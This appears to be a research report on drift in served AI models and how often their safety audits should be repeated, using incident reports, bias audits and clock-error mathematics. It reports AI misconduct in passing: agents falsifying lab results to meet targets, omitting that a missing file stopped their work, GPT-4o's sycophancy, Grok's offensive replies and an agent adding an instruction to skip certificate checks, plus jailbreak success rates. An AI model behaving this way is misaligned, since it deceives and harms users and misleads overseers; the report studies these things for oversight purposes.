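Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, went wrong three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. In February it briefly censored some sources, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change. Early on 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025), someone altered the system prompt of the version that replies to posts on X, and Grok began to bring up alleged violence against white South Africans. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" (IT-Online). The change bypassed the company's review process, Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised tighter checks and a team to monitor Grok around the clock, and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

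The July incident had a different cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to other code brought back old instructions that xAI had meant to abandon. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the offensive replies on the morning of 8 July, then removed instructions and tested the results to find the lines responsible. One of them, which Willison (2025) reproduces, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". A test at a random time that year would have had about a 1 in 550 chance of falling within those 16 hours.

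Smaller faults can last much longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes errors in its serving systems in August and September 2025. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4, at first 0.8 percent, went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August misrouted more requests, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Meanwhile, a faulty setting made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token.

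Users complained from early August, but Anthropic opened its investigation only late in the month and did not finish fixing the routing on its own platforms until 16 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and partly because the results were noisy. Sending a test request every hour would not have worked much better at first, when the routing error affected 0.8 percent of requests. The error would have affected about one test request every five days, too few to change a daily average much. The same error affected at most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's.

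Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its programming tool to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that the model did by default. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every turn thereafter, so Claude seemed forgetful. The fix came on 10 April.
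- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of tests then found a drop of 3 percent on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so an outsider who monitored only the API would have missed the faults. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults. The complaints had become news by 14 April, when Nolan (2026) published *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, the company reset customers' usage limits and explained what had happened.

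All of Anthropic's faults affected the quality of answers, and the company did not report any effect on safety. But Anthropic took weeks to find them even with full access to its own systems, so an outside auditor who relied on the company to report every change would have learned of them late.

### Change without new weights

In most of these incidents, nobody had retrained the model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists users' prompts and feedback, as well as the parts of the served system, among the places where drift can start. A model that searches the web can also answer the same question differently a month later because the web has changed. Since 13 November 2026, DeepSeek's customers have been able to turn on web search and, separately, a safety check on requests and answers, while calling the same "deepseek-flash".

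A system with memory can change as it gains experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that use experience to make lasting changes to their memories, tools and prompts, and cites evidence that even harmless experience can weaken safety as it accumulates. It describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites another's instructions. Some tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited this instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

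A developer can find and delete a faulty instruction or document. Finding and removing a fault would be harder if the model's weights changed while it was in use, which researchers call continual learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a hypothetical programming assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and most of those who object have a legitimate purpose. The assistant learns that giving way usually pleases people, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less, though no one has attacked it or released an update. New learning can overwrite the model's safety training because both are stored in the same weights.

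Continual learning would change a model more often than any other process described here, because many small updates would replace occasional releases. It is also the least established in practice. The Oxford post, from January 2026, says that continual learning had not reached the most advanced models at scale and was probably some way off. At that time, the models people used learned nothing from conversations until the developer trained and released a new version.

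An audit can go out of date even if nothing in the served system changes. Suppose the system that complied with 2 percent of an auditor's dangerous requests stays unchanged, but a month later someone publishes a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's refusals. The system would still comply with 2 percent of the original 2,000 requests, but it might comply with far more if they were reworded with the jailbreak. Users can also find dangerous applications that the auditor never thought to test. Neither of Chauvin and colleagues' methods would raise an alarm, because the model would be as likely as before to give any particular reply to a given prompt. If the provider then retrains the model to block the jailbreak, the monitor may flag the retrained model, a month or more after the risk went up.

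## How far does behaviour move, and is the movement steady?

Counting changes shows how often a served model changes, but to set an interval, an auditor also needs to know how far its behaviour moves and whether it moves at a constant rate. Facchini put the same questions to the same dated snapshot three times in 13 months, just enough to compare a long gap with a short one. However, that audit measured bias in investment decisions, and most studies of safety behaviour compare a model with its successor rather than with its own earlier behaviour.

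### One snapshot at three dates

The model acted as a venture investor and judged a pitch for an AI tool for learning languages. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini used 36 names, three for each combination of two genders and six origins. The six universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and one less prestigious university in each of their countries. Pairing every name with every university gave 216 founders. Each run sent every profile to the model 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

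The runs took place on 14 September 2025, 14 September 2026 and 18 October 2026. Of the four models in the first run, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. The first two runs used byte-identical prompts, so a change in wording cannot explain a change in the answers between them.

Facchini reports each effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average amounts divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The origin effects compare each group with White American names, and the country effects compare Chinese and British universities with American ones. The last column shows the size of the change over the year divided by the size of the change over the following five weeks.

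| Effect on the amount offered | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Ratio of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 10.2 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 1.0 |
| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 4.1 |
| Han Chinese name | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 | 8.1 |
| Kurdish name | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
| Latinx name | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 | 1.1 |
| Roma name | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
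| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 2.2 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 6.1 |

Founders from elite universities received €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. The extra money for founders with French names disappeared.

In a joint test of all nine effects, the probability that chance alone would produce differences this large between the two years is 0.005. Which effects changed is less clear. With nine separate tests at the 5 percent level, there is about a one in three chance that at least one looks significant by luck, so Facchini applies the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. The strictest version of the analysis also treats the 36 names, rather than the 5,400 calls, as the independent observations, because a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to gender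 or origin. In that version, the French effect has a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.13 after it, and none of the nine effects is significant after correction. If every call counts as independent, four are significant after correction: the elite, French, Chinese-university and British-university effects.

The pattern moved, but not very far. For five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, Facchini could rule out a change as large as 0.20. The fall in the elite premium was uneven. It came almost entirely from founders who had studied in the United States, whose premium dropped from €29,269 to €17,629. The premium barely changed for those who had studied in Britain or China.

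In 2025 Facchini's software did not record which model the provider reported as having answered, and OpenAI's billing history no longer goes back that far. The paper therefore claims only that the responses returned under the model identifier have changed, and leaves open whether OpenAI changed how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model.

### Testing for a steady rate

Facchini uses the ratios in the last column to compare a year's change with ordinary variation between runs. This report also uses them for a rough test of whether the drift was steady, which the paper does not include.

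The first gap was 365 days and the second was 34. If an effect drifts at a constant rate, it should change 10.7 times as much over the first gap as over the second (365/34). If it follows a random walk, a path of many small independent steps, the typical change grows with the square root of time, so the ratio should be about 3.3. If the model did not change and the differences are only noise, the ratio should be about 1, because the length of the gap has no effect.

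The nine ratios run from 1.0 to 10.2, with a median of 3.0. This looks like a random walk. The spread also fits, since a random walk would put about half the ratios between 1.4 and 7.9, and five of the nine are in that range. The directions of movement are also consistent with a random walk. Five of the nine effects moved one way during the year and back again in the next five weeks. A steady drift would produce no reversals, a random walk four or five, and pure noise six.

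But sampling noise makes the test uninformative. If the elite premium's fall of 0.10 was perfectly steady, it should have fallen by a further 0.009 in the last five weeks. The difference between two runs of 5,400 calls has a standard error of about 0.036 for this effect, four times that movement, so Facchini's five-week measurement would be mostly noise whatever the model did. With noise of this size in all nine effects, steady drift predicts a median ratio of about 3.5 instead of 10.7. A single jump at some point in the year, with no change before or after, predicts about 3.6, and a random walk about 3. The observed 3.0 is compatible with all three.

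The reversals are weak evidence for a similar reason. The September 2026 run ends one gap and begins the other, so if its figure for some effect was too low by chance, that effect would seem to fall during the year and recover afterwards.

The nine effects are not independent evidence. All five origin effects fell, but each is measured against the same six White American founder names, so all five would fall if the model became more generous to those names and treated everyone else as before. All nine effects also come from one model at one company, on one task.

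The joint test makes the noise-only explanation the hardest to defend, but the data are not enough to choose among the other three. Testing on more dates would help more than making each run larger. To detect a steady movement of 0.009 in five weeks, each run would need roughly 350,000 calls. Thirteen monthly runs of the original size would need about 70,000 calls in total, less than a third of the 248,400 that Facchini made across all models. A change as large as the French one would be visible in those runs as a slope or a step.

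### Why a monitor could see nothing

The hourly monitoring described earlier recorded no change in 6.9 endpoint-years at OpenAI. Facchini found a change in the one OpenAI snapshot tested, but the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The two studies hardly overlap in time. The series published by Chauvin and colleagues end by December 2025, three months into the year Facchini's audit covers, so a change in the spring or summer of 2026 would appear only in the audit. Chauvin and colleagues also looked for much larger changes, since their rule flagged only big, sudden shifts in the reply to the letter "x". In Facchini's audit, GPT-4.1 invested every time in both years and its average offer fell by 4.7 percent. A change like that need not have much effect on the first token of an unrelated reply.

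A change to OpenAI's infrastructure could have caused the difference in GPT-4.1, though no document shows that one did. According to the provider documents that Facchini collected, OpenAI acknowledges that it alters its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change the output of the same model. The joint result could also be a fluke, which would happen about once in 200 such tests of an unchanged model.

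If a monitor with a high threshold raises no alarm, that is good evidence that nobody has swapped the model, but much weaker evidence that an audit's results still hold.

### Large moves in five weeks

Facchini ran five models in both September and October 2026 under unchanged names. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Mistral Large showed no statistically significant change after correction. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, which was significant even under the strict test (corrected p = 0.009).

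Claude's premium moved more in five weeks than GPT-4.1's did in a year. With a tolerance of 0.10, the clock formula gives an interval of about a year for GPT-4.1 and 20 days for Claude. The 20-day interval assumes that Claude keeps moving at the same rate, which is implausible because its premium would pass 2.5 within a year. Either there was a one-time change, or the measurement varies more from run to run than the standard errors suggest.

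In the October run, the first fifth of the calls took 48 minutes and the remaining four-fifths took only 18, so Anthropic may have served them differently. Claude's offers also became more scattered, and the share at exactly €420,000 rose from 4.7 to 28.2 percent. Facchini used the same code and settings as in September. But with only one repeat per model, Facchini could not estimate the normal variation between runs, and leaves open whether this was a real step change or noise.

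The premium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, though the change did not pass the strict test. Within the September run alone, it had risen from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second. One run is therefore a poor baseline for measuring drift in a model like this, however many calls the run contains.

### Successors and the choice of yardstick

When a provider retires a snapshot, its customers must move to another model, and the audit of the old model may not describe the new one. Facchini compared each of the four original models with the successor its provider offered in September 2026. In all four pairs, the nine effects taken together differed between the two models. Only OpenAI's pair ran on the same day, so in the other three the effect of changing models can't be separated from the effect of a year passing.

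The main bias kept the same direction but changed in size and form. Founders from elite universities did better in all sixteen runs of the original test, across five providers. DeepSeek's older model funded elite and other founders at similar rates, with a gap of 7 percentage points, but gave the elite ones €30,435 more when it invested. In its successor, the gap in funding rates was 33 points and the gap in amounts was €9,403. An auditor who checked only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported a large improvement.

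The size and even the direction of a change can depend on how it is measured. With Mistral's successor, the elite premium more than doubled in Cohen's *d*, from 0.23 to 0.51, but shrank in euros, from €24,084 to €19,691. Cohen's *d* rose because the new model's offers varied much less, and the formula divides by that variation. Over five weeks, Claude's premium rose by about a quarter in *d* but nearly doubled in euros, from about €37,000 to €71,000.

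The clock calculation needs a single measurable error, but here two reasonable measures can disagree about whether the model got better or worse.

An auditor also has to keep the test the same. In a third study, Facchini gave six models six pitches, from bookkeeping software to second-hand children's clothes. The elite premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations, but for five of the models its size varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 depending on the pitch. By comparison, GPT-4.1's premium fell by only a fifth in a year, so an auditor who changed the pitch between audits could easily mistake the effect of the new pitch for drift.

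### How many answers can change while the average stays put

An average failure rate can also hide movement. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose counting the share of requests whose outcome differs from one version to the next. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as "answer" or "refuse", the measure is

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

For a safety test with two outcomes, *D* follows from three numbers. If the old version fails on a share *p* of the requests, the new one on a share *q*, and both fail on a share *a*, then

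*D* = *p* + *q* − 2*a*

If the system that complied with 40 of 2,000 dangerous requests in its audit complies with 40 again after an update, its failure rate is 2 percent both times, and the error by the clock comparison is zero. *D* is also zero if they are the same 40 requests, but if none are the same, 80 outcomes have changed and *D* is 4 percent. On a harder test that both versions fail 30 percent of the time, up to 60 percent of the outcomes could change without changing the failure rate.

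A nearly complete turnover of failures may be realistic. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested attacks on four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models and found that only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of the attacks that drew harmful content from one generation also worked on another. If 5 percent of the 40 failures carried over, two requests would still get help, the other 38 would now be refused, and 38 that used to be refused would get help, so *D* would be 3.8 percent. These results may exaggerate the turnover, because the researchers evolved each attack against a particular model, so it suited that model best.

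Even an unchanged model has a *D* above zero. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent the same harmful requests repeatedly to small open-weight models. On average, 7.8 percent of the decisions to refuse or comply flipped between runs at temperature zero, and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0. A *D* of 3.8 percent could not be distinguished from noise of that size. Auditors can correct for this by also testing the old version several times and counting only the difference beyond the variation between its own runs.

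Abbas and colleagues caution that a changed outcome may be an improvement, and that *D* doesn't register a change when a model answers a request both times but the second answer is more dangerous. *D* is useful for picking out the requests that someone should read.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of drift, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In the first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and many readers concluded that the model had become stupid. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried composite numbers, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". If that pattern held generally, both versions would score about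 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, even though almost every answer had changed.

The use of only prime numbers in the original test probably doesn't fully explain the fall in GPT-4's accuracy. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers, accuracy still fell from 84 to 51 percent. The critics' other main objection was to the finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted these as errors. GPT-4 gave direct answers to 21 percent of sensitive questions in March and 5 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2 to 8 percent.

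The study compared two explicitly different versions, as Chauvin and colleagues note. It is therefore evidence about how far an update can move behaviour, not about whether a fixed snapshot stays fixed. People still cite it as proof that providers alter models in secret, which it does not show.

### Refusals and jailbreaks from one release to the next

Studies that repeat a safety test on successive releases have the same limitation. These studies matter most to customers who use an alias or whose snapshot is about to be retired.

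Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave four models and then their successors the same 726 adversarial prompts, and had people rate how harmful the replies were. Half the prompts included an image and the rest were text only.

| Developer | Models | Attack success, older model | Attack success, newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
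| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

Different people rated the two rounds, 17 in the first and 12 in the second, so part of the change could come from the raters. But a stricter panel would have raised all four developers' figures, and two of them fell. GPT's overall figure rose even though attacks in text alone succeeded slightly less often than before. Attacks with images succeeded 27 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright less often than their predecessors, which probably explains some of the rise.

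Results for AI agents are equally mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 40 workplace tasks in which breaking a rule was the easy way to reach a target. In one, an agent had to recruit 50 patients for a clinical trial when only 30 were eligible, and it could alter the laboratory results of the rest. Across nine pairs of older and newer models, the share of runs with a serious violation rose in four and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise, and both were increases, from 6.3 percent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 percent in GPT-5.5 and from 40.0 percent in Grok 4.1 to 62.8 percent in Grok 4.20. The GPT increase was about fifteen times the tolerance of one percentage point in the worked example of an audit.

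Even a minor release can undo an earlier gain in jailbreak resistance. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found Claude Fable 5 harder to jailbreak than the older Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 easier than either. The size of the drop from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is uncertain because the attacking model also changed.

Behaviour sometimes changes little between model generations. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that refusal behaviour differs less between generations of one model family than between families. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, Meta's models produced almost no unsafe text on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, and their rate of excessive refusals rose only from 6.6 to 8.6 percent. The paper concludes that one snapshot can reasonably represent its family. This is compatible with Ford and colleagues'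 results, in which attacks succeeded least often against Claude and most often against Pixtral in both rounds. A family's rank can stay the same even when its failure rate doubles. ToxiGen is also too easy for these models to reveal much, since a rate of unsafe text that starts near zero can barely fall and will rise only if something goes badly wrong.

Developers run their own comparisons before a release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They did fewer things they should not have done in simulated office work, but in two tests they were more likely to omit that something, such as a missing file, had stopped them from finishing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, prevent many of these omissions, so customers who use the models outside Codex may see more of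 them.

A comparison like this doesn't give a single number for how far behaviour has moved, as comparing two clock readings would for time. It also includes only released models. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra two months earlier because it did worse on safety, so the steps between released models are smaller than those between all the models the company trains.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

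The filter can fail. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

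Among other changes, OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a training signal. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together, in OpenAI's assessment, they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from the standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to release it measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead.

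GPT-4o's sycophancy jumped, stayed high for a few days, and then fell back to its earlier level. Someone who tested the model on 20 April and again on 5 May would have found no difference and calculated a drift rate of zero. Dividing the amount of drift an auditor will tolerate by that rate would put no limit on the time between audits, even though the model had become sycophantic enough between the two tests for OpenAI to withdraw the update.

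## What interval follows if change is random or comes in jumps?

The straight-line clock formula cannot handle a single-step change like the one in GPT-4o's sycophancy. Clock engineers have other methods for errors that wander at random or jump. For a served model, the same mathematics gives an interval of three weeks to two years, depending on the kind of change the auditor assumes.

### Clocks that wander or jump

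Once an engineer has subtracted the known rate at which a clock gains or loses time, most of the remaining error is a random walk. Many of the small gains and losses cancel, so a clock left unchecked for four times as long is only about twice as far off.

Zucca and Tavella (2015), in *A mathematical model for the atomic clock error in case of jumps*, calculate the error of a rubidium clock on a satellite of Galileo, the European navigation system. The operators expect to reset the clock every 100 minutes. By then its error has a standard deviation of 0.4 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) and is within 0.8 nanoseconds of zero 95 percent of the time.

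Satellite clocks also sometimes change their rate abruptly. If this clock's rate jumps by one part in a trillion 100 seconds after a reset, the error at the next reset is 5.9 nanoseconds, give or take the same 0.8. If the jump comes 5,000 seconds after the reset, the error is only about 1 nanosecond, because it has little time to build up. *Optimizing Resilient Time Delivery Through Estimation Calculations* (Cosart, 2022) describes a worse case, in which an oscillator's rate jumped on the twelfth day of a measurement. Running on its own, the oscillator built up an error of more than 150 microseconds instead of the usual 1 to 10.

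After a jump in a clock's rate, its owner has some time before the error becomes serious, but a model's users usually have none, because an update takes full effect with the next request. An update is more like a jump in the time the clock shows, as when someone knocks the minute hand. Zucca and Tavella's equations also include jumps of this kind, which add their full size to the error at once.

### What the Allan deviation can distinguish

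To find out what kind of error a clock has, engineers usually calculate its Allan deviation. This measures how much the clock's average rate changes from one stretch of time to the next. It starts from readings of the error, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, at equal spacing τ. The average rate between two readings is their difference divided by τ, and Levine defines the Allan variance as half the mean square of the change in that rate:

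σ*ᵧ*²(τ) = ½ × average of [(*x*ₖ₊₁ − 2*x*ₖ + *x*ₖ₋₁) / τ]²

The Allan deviation is the square root of half the average squared change in rate from one interval to the next. Suppose a clock is 0, 10, 22 and 31 seconds fast at noon on four successive days. It gained 10, 12 and 9 seconds, so its daily rate changed by +2 and then by −3. The squares of these changes are 4 and 9, half their average is 3.25, and the Allan deviation is about 1.8 seconds a day. A clock that gained exactly ten seconds every day would have an Allan deviation of zero.

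The engineer then repeats the calculation for longer spacings, using every second reading, every third and so on. The kind of noise determines how the result rises or falls as the spacing grows.

| Source of the error | Allan deviation as τ grows | Typical time error |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings only | Falls as 1/τ | Does not grow |
| Random noise in the rate | Falls as 1/√τ | Grows as √τ |
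| Flicker noise, where the rate has a short memory | Stays level | Grows as τ |
| Random walk in the rate | Grows as √τ | Grows as τ × √τ |
| Steady change in the rate | Grows as τ | Grows as τ² |

Levine warns that flicker noise can look like a trend over short periods, so analysts may be tempted to treat it as one. An auditor with three or four results that all moved in the same direction could make the same mistake.

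No one can yet draw this curve for a served model, because the method needs evenly spaced readings and Facchini's were uneven. Thirteen monthly runs, covering one year, would be enough to start. However, estimates for long gaps rest on few pairs of readings, so analysts often stop at a gap equal to a third of the number of readings. A year of monthly runs would therefore describe gaps of up to about four months.

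Even a complete curve might not reveal jumps. *The Allan variance in the presence of a compound Poisson process* (Formichella, 2016) derives the Allan variance of a clock whose rate jumps at random times by random amounts. The formula has the same form as for a clock whose rate wanders continuously and also drifts, so an analyst cannot tell the two apart from the curve. *Atomic clocks and the continuous-time random-walk* (Formichella, Camparo and Tavella, 2017) reports that the jump model is a good fit for the rubidium clocks on one generation of GPS satellites.

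Whether a model changes randomly or in jumps matters a great deal for audits. For example, two hypothetical models might each have a tolerance of 0.20 on some measure of bias. The first drifts randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.10 over a year. The second stays still except for a jump of 0.50, up or down, once every 25 years on average. Both have a mean squared movement of 0.01 a year and the same Allan deviation. After a year without a check, the drifting model is outside the tolerance in 4.6 percent of cases and the jumping one in 3.9 percent.

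Suppose that an auditor tests both models every month and the developer corrects any error found. The wandering model will almost never leave the tolerance of 0.20, because that is about seven times its typical movement in a month. The other model is still just as likely to jump at some point in the year, and frequent audits only shorten the time before someone notices.

### Three rules for the interval

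Let *E* be the tolerance and *T* the interval. For an error that grows steadily at rate *r*, the clock formula with an exact setting is

*T* = *E* / *r*

In a random walk, the error after time *T* has a standard deviation of σ × √*T*, where σ is the typical movement in one year. No interval guarantees that the error stays within *E*, so the auditor has to accept some risk. A normally distributed error is within *z* standard deviations of zero 95 percent of the time if *z* is 1.96. Setting *z* × σ × √*T* equal to *E* gives

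*T* = (*E* / (*z* × σ))²

Doubling the tolerance makes this interval four times as long. If the change is a pure random walk, audits before the latest one don't help predict it. Levine points out that for a clock that drifts this way, the best forecast of the next reading is the current one, with no averaging.

For jumps, let λ be the average number of changes a year, and suppose that they arrive independently of one another. Divide the interval into *n* short pieces, each with a chance of λ*T*/*n* of containing a change. The chance that none of them does is (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ*T*) as the pieces become shorter. The chance of at least one change is therefore 1 − e^(−λ*T*). To keep it at or below *p*, the auditor must return after

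*T* = −ln(1 − *p*) / λ

For a 5 percent risk, this is 0.0513 divided by λ.

The comparison uses a tolerance of 0.20 and two measurements from earlier. GPT-4.1's preference for founders from elite universities moved by 0.10 in a year, and hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints found 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

| Kind of change | Calculation | Longest interval | Situation after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
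| Steady drift | 0.20 / 0.10 | 2 years | Half the tolerance used up |
| Random walk | (0.20 / (1.96 × 0.10))² | About 1 year | 4.6% chance of being outside |
| Jumps | 0.0513 / 0.86 | 22 days | 58% chance of at least one change |

The third row uses a stricter standard than the other two because it counts any detected change, even one that moves the bias by less than 0.20. It shows how long a system is likely to stay unchanged after an audit. By that standard, an annual audit is more likely than not to be out of date by the next one.

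### How firm these numbers are

The audit interval under a random walk depends on σ, which is hard to estimate from a single movement of 0.10. That movement gives a 95 percent confidence interval for σ of 0.045 to 3.2, which corresponds to audit intervals from five years down to nine hours. All nine effects in Facchini's audit together give a better estimate. Their root-mean-square movement over the year was 0.14, which shortens the audit interval from a year to about six months. Some of that movement was sampling noise, so the true audit interval may be a little longer.

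The formula also uses only the error at the end of the interval. A random walk can cross the limit and come back before anyone checks. In *The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process as a model for filtered white noise*, Bibbona, Panfilo and Tavella (2008) therefore ask how long a clock will run before its error first crosses a threshold. For a simple random walk, the chance that the error crosses the limit at some point is about twice the chance that it is outside the limit at the end, so the one-year interval carries a risk of about 10 percent. Reducing that to 5 percent means replacing 1.96 with 2.24 and auditing after nine and a half months. The average time to the first crossing, *E*²/σ², is four years, but an auditor who waited that long would be too late more often than not.

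Tavella and Meo's *The Range Covered by a Clock Error* gives a similar calculation for a caesium clock over 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours). The clock's error at the end is typically about 3 nanoseconds, but in one case in ten, its largest and smallest errors during that time differ by more than 7.5 nanoseconds.

Bibbona and colleagues add a pull towards zero in their own model, so large errors tend to shrink, much as they would if a developer noticed faults and repaired them. They caution that a very large error can be intolerable even if it is brief. Grok's 16 hours of offensive replies in July 2025 would be a fair example.

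The 37 changes are consistent with a true jump rate anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, which corresponds to intervals of 31 to 16 days. The changes were not fully independent. Chauvin and colleagues note that two of them affected free versions of models whose paid versions also changed, so the total probably counts two events twice. The changes fell on 29 endpoints, compared with about 34 expected if every endpoint had been equally likely to change, partly because some providers make changes more often than others. For an auditor, the provider's own rate is more useful than the average, if there are enough data to estimate it.

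### Why a larger tolerance may not help

The jump formula does not include the tolerance because, if every jump is much larger than the tolerance, the first one exceeds it whether the tolerance is 0.20 or 0.40. With steady drift, by contrast, an auditor who accepts twice the error can wait twice as long, and with a random walk four times as long.

In the workplace tests of AI agents, the rate of serious violations rose by about 15 percentage points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, so raising the tolerance from one point to ten would not have extended the audit interval by even a day. After the model swap at Together AI that Chauvin and colleagues confirmed, the old audit described a model that customers could no longer reach under that name, and any agreement between the two models' results would have been due to chance.

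Most changes are probably smaller than that. Let *q* be the share that push the safety result beyond the tolerance. Harmful changes then arrive at a rate of *q* × λ, and the interval for a 5 percent risk is

*T* = 0.0513 / (*q* × λ)

| Share of changes that matter | Harmful changes a year | Interval for a 5% risk | Chance of one within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.86 | 22 days | 58% |
| 50% | 0.43 | 44 days | 35% |
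| 25% | 0.22 | 87 days | 19% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 7 months | 8% |
| 6% | 0.05 | 1 year | 5% |

An annual audit therefore keeps the risk to 5 percent only if no more than about one change in 17 is harmful. A larger tolerance reduces *q* only to the extent that some jumps fall between the old limit and the new one.

Nobody has measured *q* for changes under a fixed name. In the tests of AI agents, serious violations clearly increased in two of nine upgrades, or 22 percent. If the same share applied to the monitored changes, the interval would be about 98 days. But a new release usually changes more than a repair to serving software does, so 22 percent is probably too high for the changes a monitor finds at a typical endpoint.

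An error in λ could have the opposite effect. If many changes are of kinds the monitors cannot detect, such as new filters, harmful changes could be more frequent than *q* × 0.86 even if the estimate of *q* is right.

### What zero observed changes can establish

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no change in 6.9 endpoint-years. This puts an upper bound on the rate of change, but it does not justify an unlimited interval between audits.

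If the true rate is λ, the chance of seeing no change is e^(−6.9λ). The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

λ = −ln(0.05) / 6.9 = 3.0 / 6.9 = 0.43 a year

A rate above 0.43 changes a year would probably have produced at least one change, but a lower rate is hard to rule out. At 0.43 changes a year, an audit has a 5 percent chance of being out of date after about 44 days and a 35 percent chance after a year.

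The bound treats the endpoints as 19 separate experiments. If OpenAI changed its serving software for all of them at once, they would amount to a single experiment lasting about four months, the average time each endpoint was observed. The upper bound would then be about eight changes a year. The truth is presumably in between, since some changes affect one model and others affect the whole platform.

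To justify an annual audit at a 5 percent risk by this method, a monitor would need 58 endpoint-years without a change. Collecting these from 19 independent endpoints would take about three years, and OpenAI would probably have retired many of the models by then.

### The cost of an audit and the cost of waiting

A 5 percent risk is a convention that doesn't account for the cost of an audit or the harm a bad change does. Engineers who inspect machinery face a similar choice. A standby generator may fail without anyone noticing until the next test, and testing more often finds the fault sooner but costs more. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan set out the general theory in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (1963).

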